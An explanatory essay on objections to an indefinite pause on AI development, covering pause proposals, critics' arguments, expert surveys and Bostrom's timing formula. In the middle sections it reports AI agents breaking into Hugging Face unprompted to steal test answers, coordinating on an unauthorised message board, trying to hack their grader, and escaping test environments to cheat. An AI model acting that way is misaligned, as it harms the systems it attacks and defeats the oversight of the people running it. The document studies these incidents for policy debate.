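# Objections to an Indefinite Pause on AI Development

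## What an indefinite pause is, and who objects to one

An indefinite pause on AI development is a legal halt to building more advanced artificial intelligence, with no fixed end date. It might last decades without being permanent. Campaigners and researchers have called for one since 2023, and in 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills that would partly implement one. Some critics of a pause expect AI to turn out safe more or less by itself, while others think AI could kill everyone and expect a halt to make that more likely.

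Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of their successors. Training is the automated process that sets a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers on which its behaviour depends. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Compute is this computing power, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

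The fear of catastrophe starts with how AI models are trained. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the finished weights what goals, if any, it has picked up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, and might kill people to stop them building rivals or as a side effect of pursuing something else. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Events in 2026 added to the worry. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that over the summer several AI agents,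 systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute's staff wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain".

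### Proposals since 2023

The first widely noticed proposal for a pause was a modest one, made in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed it on 29 March. Two days later the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

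Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years, refused to sign the letter because, Business Insider reported, he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little to solve it. He expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. His call for a ban that was "indefinite and worldwide" brought the idea of an indefinite pause into the debate.

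Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The essay *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the debate, reports that the organisers could find nobody willing to defend a six-month pause, even though thousands of people, including many of the debaters, had signed the letter calling for one. People had signed to support something else, but they disagreed about what it was.

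By 2025 the demands had grown. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. In October tens of thousands of people, including researchers and well-known figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, then drafted a treaty to implement such a ban, with limits on training and research under a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect the halt could last decades and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

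In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

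In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a similar ban on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law in the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back the bill. The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was open to narrower measures on national security. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open the first House of Commons debate on the subject.

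### Which halts count as indefinite

Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses who took part in the 2023 debate, supplied a usable definition. On his account legal restrictions amount to an indefinite pause if they do two things:

- They prevent the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would have spread without them.
- They have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last for ever.

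By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

The ten years are counted from when advanced AI would otherwise have spread, a date nobody can observe. If that date were 2030, a halt that ended in 2038 would not qualify, whatever its sponsors had called it, but one that lasted until 2041 would. So when a law passes, people can only guess whether it will turn out to be an indefinite pause. Barnett saw three ways such a pause could come about. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that nobody manages to build anything.

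In 2023 he put the chance that society would impose an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. This was a personal judgement, not based on a model, and he meant it as a warning because he thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. He made the estimate three years before the American and British bills, when far fewer legislators supported a legal halt of any length, and the low end looks harder to defend now than it did then.

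Yudkowsky's worldwide halt and the draft treaty aim to meet both of Barnett's criteria. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is harder to classify because it ends once a new agency is running and has rules in force, which might take two years or twenty.

### Shorter, narrower and slower alternatives

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from critics attacking one kind of halt while supporters defend another. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the 2023 exchange, came away thinking that many opponents were objecting to something supporters did not have in mind.

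A short pause lasts a fixed number of months, like the one in the 2023 letter. The standard objection is that it achieves nothing. *Pause For Thought* explains that most people in the debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause would barely interrupt them. Yudkowsky could agree with this, because the objection applies to short pauses and not to an indefinite one.

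A conditional pause begins when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated safety conditions are met. Supporters reason that developers can pause for only a limited time, so they should do it when it helps most, which is just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. How long the pause can last depends on the lead over less careful rivals. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, *Pause For Thought* suggests, they could stop for just under two years and still stay ahead. One leading company could do this alone. Several have promised something similar. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop under certain conditions, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

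Barnett's best-known objection to an indefinite pause is that chips and training methods keep getting cheaper, so over decades only something like a global police state could stop people from building advanced AI. This objection does not apply to the conditional pause, because one company can stop for eighteen months without a police state. A different objection to the conditional pause is that developers may not recognise the brink until they are past it, but that does not count against proposals to stop now.

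Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the term in the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (September 2026) discussed. A common argument against halts is that they create an overhang, in which computing power and better methods accumulate unused and capabilities jump when the pause ends and developers apply them all at once. This argument is much weaker against pacing, because developers who keep training at a reduced rate use some of what would otherwise accumulate, and there is no single day when restrictions lift and everyone rushes.

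A ban on superintelligence alone would seem to leave every less capable system legal. The objection that a halt would deprive doctors of better diagnostic software is a fair one against stopping all frontier AI, but it doesn't obviously apply to this narrower ban. What the ban would actually leave legal depends on how it defines superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The American definition also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar.

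Enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires an even lower limit. Scher and colleagues want to stop work before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because they fear superintelligence would follow too quickly for anyone to react. They therefore set their limit on training compute below the amount used to train some models already in use in 2025. In practice, their ban on superintelligence is an indefinite pause on frontier AI, so all the objections to such a pause apply to it.

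### Three groups of critics

People reject an indefinite pause for reasons that are not very consistent with one another, and some people hold more than one of them. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the disagreements were overwhelmingly about predictions and rarely about values. Those who were optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. That seems right, but it describes some critics better than others.

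It fits those who think the risk is small. Nora Belrose argued in the debate that developers' success in making language models behave, for example by refusing to produce racist text, suggests that alignment is going fairly well. Manheim was surprised to meet people who expected AI systems to be aligned by default, with no enforced safety measures. Steven Byrnes and others replied that good behaviour under training proves little, because a system with quite different goals might also say nice things to the people who have power over it. If the optimists are right, any halt would bring almost no benefit. Even so, they have less reason than the others to resist a conditional pause. They expect that the danger sign will probably never appear, in which case the pause would never start and would do no harm, provided the sign isn't triggered by mistake.

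Other critics accept that the risk is real but think the benefits of AI outweigh it. Barnett stresses that people now alive would lose enormous gains in income and faster cures for disease and ageing. He also belongs partly with the optimists, because he finds the evidence that a catastrophe is coming too thin, though he grants that one would be worse than a global police state. *Pause For Thought* focuses more on the dangers facing a world that never gets AI. It estimates a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, and a better than 50% chance that without AI civilisation will be dead or in steep decline within a century. These are guesses, and even if they are correct they do not settle the matter, because a short, well-aimed pause might greatly reduce the first danger while hardly adding to the second. *Pause For Thought* accepts this and is willing to try a conditional pause. It argues against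 a halt long enough to forfeit the technology.

The last group takes the danger very seriously and expects a pause to make it worse. Belrose, though optimistic about alignment, compiled the fullest list of ways this could happen. For example, the researchers who care least about safety could move to laboratories in countries that have not paused, governments there could invest heavily to get ahead, safety research could slow down because it needs official approval, and the question of when to lift the pause could become a culture war. Five of the ten harms on the list arise only if some countries stay outside the agreement. These are strong objections to a pause by the United States alone, but they barely apply to the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky asked for, if anyone could bring one about. The other five, including the culture war and enforcement becoming harder as hardware gets cheaper,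 would also affect a worldwide halt, and would get worse the longer it lasted.

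## The objection that catastrophe is too unlikely

Critics who expect AI to turn out safe have the simplest reason to reject a pause: it would cost a great deal and prevent nothing. The case for a pause rests on four premises, and these critics deny at least one of them:

1. AI developers will soon build systems so capable that people could not stop them if they acted against human interests.
2. Such systems may end up with goals that their developers did not intend.
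3. Capable systems with unintended goals may cause a catastrophe, at worst killing all or most people.
4. A pause would make such a catastrophe less likely.

People who agree about the danger still argue over the fourth premise. The objection that catastrophe is too unlikely concerns the first three.

Those three chances multiply. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that dangerous capability arrives in the next twenty years, a 30% chance that the resulting systems are misaligned, and a 30% chance that such misaligned systems kill all or most people. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%. This person's catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence kills all or most people, leaves out the first number and is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. So someone can think that AI will probably be aligned, and that misalignment probably wouldn't be fatal, and still accept estimates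 that imply a risk nobody would tolerate in an airliner.

A very low estimate requires much more confidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The lowest, under 0.01%, is from Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Someone who doubted all three premises equally would have to give each a probability of less than 5% to reach that estimate. It is easier to argue that one premise is almost certainly false, and LeCun mostly argues this about the first.

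### Whether dangerous capability is near

LeCun accepts that machines will one day outperform people, but he denies that language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, will get there. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. LeCun thinks it learns too little from text about how the physical world works, and that it cannot really plan because it has no internal model for predicting the results of its actions.

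In talks since 2023 he has added a short mathematical argument that long tasks should be hopeless. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, these errors are independent, and the answer never recovers from one. Then an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

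METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, reports that current agents can recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks (METR 2026). LeCun's algebra is correct, but his assumption that errors are permanent is wrong for this kind of work, because an agent can run its program, see that it fails and fix the error.

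His wider point is harder to test. Programming gives an agent quick, clear feedback, which much of the physical world does not. At the end of 2025 LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research, to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He has suggested that this approach might reach human level in about ten years. If he is right, the first premise still comes true, though somewhat later and by a different route, so his argument is about when to worry. The rest of his case depends on denying the second premise. He expects engineers to build limits into such systems from the start, and he sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate.

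Forecasts of slow AI progress have not done well lately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the problems. This is only one benchmark, and its questions change, but the score came about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic researcher's essay, observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Academics in the field had long avoided ambitious predictions because earlier generations had promised too much.

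AI progress may also be speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. Amodei heads an AI company and has reasons to advertise its progress, though here he cites the faster pace as a reason to slow down.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly even if laboratory progress is fast. It compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around the motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially in hospitals and other places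 where mistakes kill people. On their account, AI systems gain power only as people give it to them, and people will do so gradually, with plenty of time to notice faults.

They also expect AI's advantage over people to stay small in some of the skills a takeover would need. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people using simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

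The slow adoption of new technology is a good argument against the fear that AI will be running the whole economy in three years. It is a weaker argument against the fear of losing control of a system during its development, because that could happen inside an AI company before any hospital has bought the system. AI companies are also the fastest adopters of their own products, as the AI Security Institute's letter to the British prime minister made clear.

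### Whether such systems would be misaligned

The older case for expecting misalignment, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about a decade before ChatGPT, started from the complexity of human values. They argued that nobody could write these values down precisely enough, so a powerful machine that pursued an imprecise version would produce something horrible. Matthew Barnett replied in 2023 that GPT-4 already understood most of the nuances of ordinary morality, and acted on them, about as well as a normal adult. He concluded that telling a machine what people value had turned out to be fairly easy.

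Barnett also thought commercial incentives would help. Evolution made people selfish, whereas developers train AI systems to be patient and kind because customers want that. He accepted that an AI system might in theory hide its real intentions. But this worry depends on motives learned in training failing to carry over to new situations, and he saw no strong reason to expect that when the systems' abilities carry over well.

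The usual reply is that an agent can understand human values without acting on them, as a con artist understands honesty. METR's grading of misbehaviour by AI agents reflects this difference. It rates each incident by how deceptive the agent was and how far it *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended. Such a scale would be useless if agents misbehaved only because they misunderstood their instructions. Barnett seems to have been right about AI's understanding of human values, but that understanding has led to good conduct less reliably than he hoped.

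The best-known evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was using the agents internally and that they broke in, without being told to, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days, compared with one or two in earlier accounts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development as a result.

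Amodei sees the incident as a sign of dangerous misalignment. He stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He compares them to a "fanatically devoted collective".

Other people see the behaviour as a bad habit that training produced and the test brought out. Developers now train models partly on problems that a program can mark automatically. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass, including any cheating. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes a commenter who compares testing models for hacking to locking someone with a drinking problem in a liquor store and then calling them a violent drunk. The commenter reports that Anthropic's model Fable does not look for leaked answers or take passwords when left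 unsupervised on hard problems on an ordinary computer.

One person's experience at home is weak evidence. It would not reveal behaviour that appears once in ten thousand sessions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones. But the suggestion is reasonable, since the agents were cheating on a test. It also fits incidents at Anthropic that The Decoder mentions, in which agents got out of their test environments to cheat on tasks.

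If the cheating is a habit tied to tests, it should weaken when no score is at stake, and a change in training should be able to remove it. If it reflects a goal, it should appear in many settings, including ones where cheating earns nothing, and a capable agent might hide it. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst of them. Until somebody does this properly, it is too early to be confident in either reading.

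Even the milder reading is not very reassuring. Hundreds of agents with a habit of breaking into computers to hit a target could do enormous damage without having any other goal, and businesses set targets all the time. The difference between the two readings matters more for which kind of pause makes sense. Developers might fix a habit in months, which suggests pacing or a conditional pause. Hidden goals that nobody knows how to detect would be a much better reason for an indefinite pause.

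### Whether misalignment would be catastrophic

Barnett doubts that even a rogue AI would want to kill everyone. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, he suggests that such systems would mainly want freedom, perhaps the right to own property and choose their own work. Societies could then give them peaceful ways to pursue it, as they do for people. He also points out that people constantly deceive one another, and this has not caused human extinction.

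Barnett's argument depends on the balance of power. People with conflicting aims mostly trade with each other because they could lose a lot by fighting and can't be sure of winning. A superintelligence might lose little by fighting people. Scher and colleagues worry that it might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect, and neither would require it to dislike anyone. Barnett's argument is stronger if there are many AI systems roughly as powerful as the human institutions around them, because they could hold one another in check.

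The peaceful outcome that Barnett and Hanson imagine might still look alarming to people living in it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, presents a fairly similar scenario as a way of losing control. Axios quotes him on agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and form "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies".

Narayanan and Kapoor trust ordinary engineering to keep AI systems under control. A company can give a system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. These safeguards don't require the system to have good goals. The two writers think trying to make the model itself safe is a weak defence, because whether an action does harm often depends on context the model doesn't have.

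The Hugging Face attack gave this view mixed support. OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, failed to keep its agents inside their intended environment, and they kept up the attack for six days. But nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and OpenAI stopped some of its work. A believer in ordinary safeguards can say that the company should have used more of them and now has a strong reason to. Amodei answers that the damage was small because the agents were not capable enough to do more. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

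In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic was also less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, because its models now score so well on its best tests that the tests can no longer register further gains.

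METR then published a review of the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

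A sceptic can fairly cite the review to support the claim that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't support the usual reasons for expecting that to last. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve as well. How long the risk stays low then depends on how fast capability grows, and sceptics have a worse record on that question than on their other premises.

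### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is still the most cited survey of the field. It was carried out in October 2023 and drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Scher and colleagues cite a figure from the same survey, that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. With other wordings, the share was as high as 51%.

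Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. It also linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

Katja Grace, who runs the survey, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the headline number. The 15% response rate still leaves room for bias, and people who rarely use probabilities may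 write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace treats the answers as rough estimates, but they do refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously.

A larger survey seems to point the other way. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The survey also included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that the existential threat is not most researchers' main worry.

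The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. The second survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, a rival surveyor. It was conducted in the summer of 2024, before models trained to reason at length appeared, so both surveys record opinions about much weaker systems than today's.

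More recent forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked them in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' estimates:

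| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures overstate the chance that AI kills everyone, because they also cover disasters that could kill a billion people and leave seven billion alive. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They evidently expect serious accidents, most of them well short of mass death. Some explained that earlier disasters would push governments to adopt protective measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar.

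A sceptic who accepts the panel's numbers can put the risk this century at about 2% only if they are confident that progress will be slow. The panel also gave its answers before the Hugging Face attack.

Several people close to the work have since sounded more worried. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for alignment failures, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People who choose to work on alignment were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, but concern seems to have spread beyond them.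 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That figure combines supporters of pacing with supporters of a halt, so it is weak evidence of how many would back an indefinite pause.

### How much evidence a halt needs

Supporters of a pause often reply that it can be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely. The world has about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who haven't been born yet.

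The reply is weaker than it looks, because the benefit of a pause depends on how much of the risk it would remove. If a pause cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, and whether that justifies the pause depends on the harm the pause would do, including deaths. More basically, both pausing and continuing carry small chances of enormous harm. A worldwide pause might have a 1% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny. A rule against accepting any small chance of disaster would therefore forbid both options.

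The size of the stakes can't settle the question without evidence about which danger is more likely. Sceptics argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use force. Barnett would accept even a global police state to prevent a catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he has a strong presumption against that kind of power and wants strong evidence before accepting it. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved.

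The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written in the same year against the six-month pause, goes further. In it, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole want governments to deal with problems as they arise, using the courts, consumer protection law, civil rights law and agencies' powers to recall defective products. This works for harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as a biased hiring program. It wouldn't work for a catastrophe that kills most people, because no court or agency would be left to respond.

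AI Impacts adds that a government can't avoid uncertain forecasts by refusing to act on them, because letting development continue also relies on a guess about the risk, usually an unstated one. That seems right, but it doesn't help in choosing between guesses or justify treating an uncertain 5% estimate as a measurement.

Barnett's complaint about the lack of evidence still applies to the third premise, but no longer to the second. There is now plenty of evidence from real systems for the second premise, including hundreds of agents attacking a company nobody had told them to attack. The third still rests only on extrapolation, since no AI system has come close to killing large numbers of people on its own initiative, and breaking into a website is very far from causing human extinction.

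Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone can collect it. METR doubted that one of the more safety-conscious companies would notice if the risk from its models had risen. A sceptic who demands strong evidence should therefore want much better tests and outside inspection of AI companies, and might accept a conditional pause when the tests stop working.

Some people outside the AI safety world already think the risk is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey on AI and national security in which 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the most they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. The survey was taken before the summer's incidents. Those respondents might still prefer slower development or stricter rules to a worldwide ban.

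Proposals that involve more coercion should require more evidence. Barnett's presumption applies in full to a worldwide treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but it hardly applies to a company that stops training for a year after an attack like July's, because that takes away nobody's liberty.

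## The objection that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a pause would result in about 62 million preventable deaths a year. People who make this objection can accept that AI might kill everyone and still deny that pausing is safe.

Nick Bostrom, who is known for his warnings about AI, has worked out the objection in most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a large chance of dying on the operating table, because the disease will kill him if he refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that people now alive will all die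 without it anyway, most of them within a few decades.

Bostrom mainly argues against a halt with no end date, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. He argues from the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on people who exist now. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view deserves some weight and wants to know what follows from it, though he doesn't claim it is correct.

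### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that risk stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

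Suppose the probability of catastrophe is *x*, and a catastrophe kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Even 33% is well above the average estimate in the surveys of AI researchers. But hardly anybody proposes never building superintelligence, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. An indefinite pause might last 15 years or 50, so the relevant comparison is between launching now and launching later, when it might be safer.

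### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore works out how long people should wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. His answer is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

- t* is the wait, in years, that gives people now alive the highest life expectancy.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- r measures how fast the risk falls. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g).
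- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.

If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year removes about five percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but they had a 50% chance of dying in a catastrophe anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%. Another year would remove about two points, but about 2% of people would die during it and miss a successful launch, so waiting longer would gain nothing.

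These are the waits for other starting risks and rates of progress:

| Risk removed each year (g) | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk with 1% progress. A reader who recalculated it for the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* got 31.4, which is what the formula gives. (LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers write.)

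A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work is making slow but not negligible progress. If progress is very fast, a year or two is enough. If it is very slow, waiting is often pointless because the deaths during the wait outweigh the reduction in risk.

People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky get a very different answer from the same formula. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years, long enough to pass Barnett's ten-year test for an indefinite pause. If safety work achieves nothing, nobody should ever launch, because a 99% risk is above the 97% threshold. So much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the people he criticises is about the size of the risk, a dispute his argument at first seems to avoid.

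The formula also overstates how deadly waiting is, and a good part of the case for hurrying comes from this simplification. At 170,000 deaths a day, less than 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, but Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%. His figure assumes that a person with 40 years left is as likely to die this year as in any later one, whereas most people die old. The best wait depends on the death rate around the time of the launch. With a death rate of 1%, the best wait for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is 17 years instead of 9.4. For a risk that starts at 20%, it is more than eight years instead of eight months.

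### Discounting, caution and the worst off

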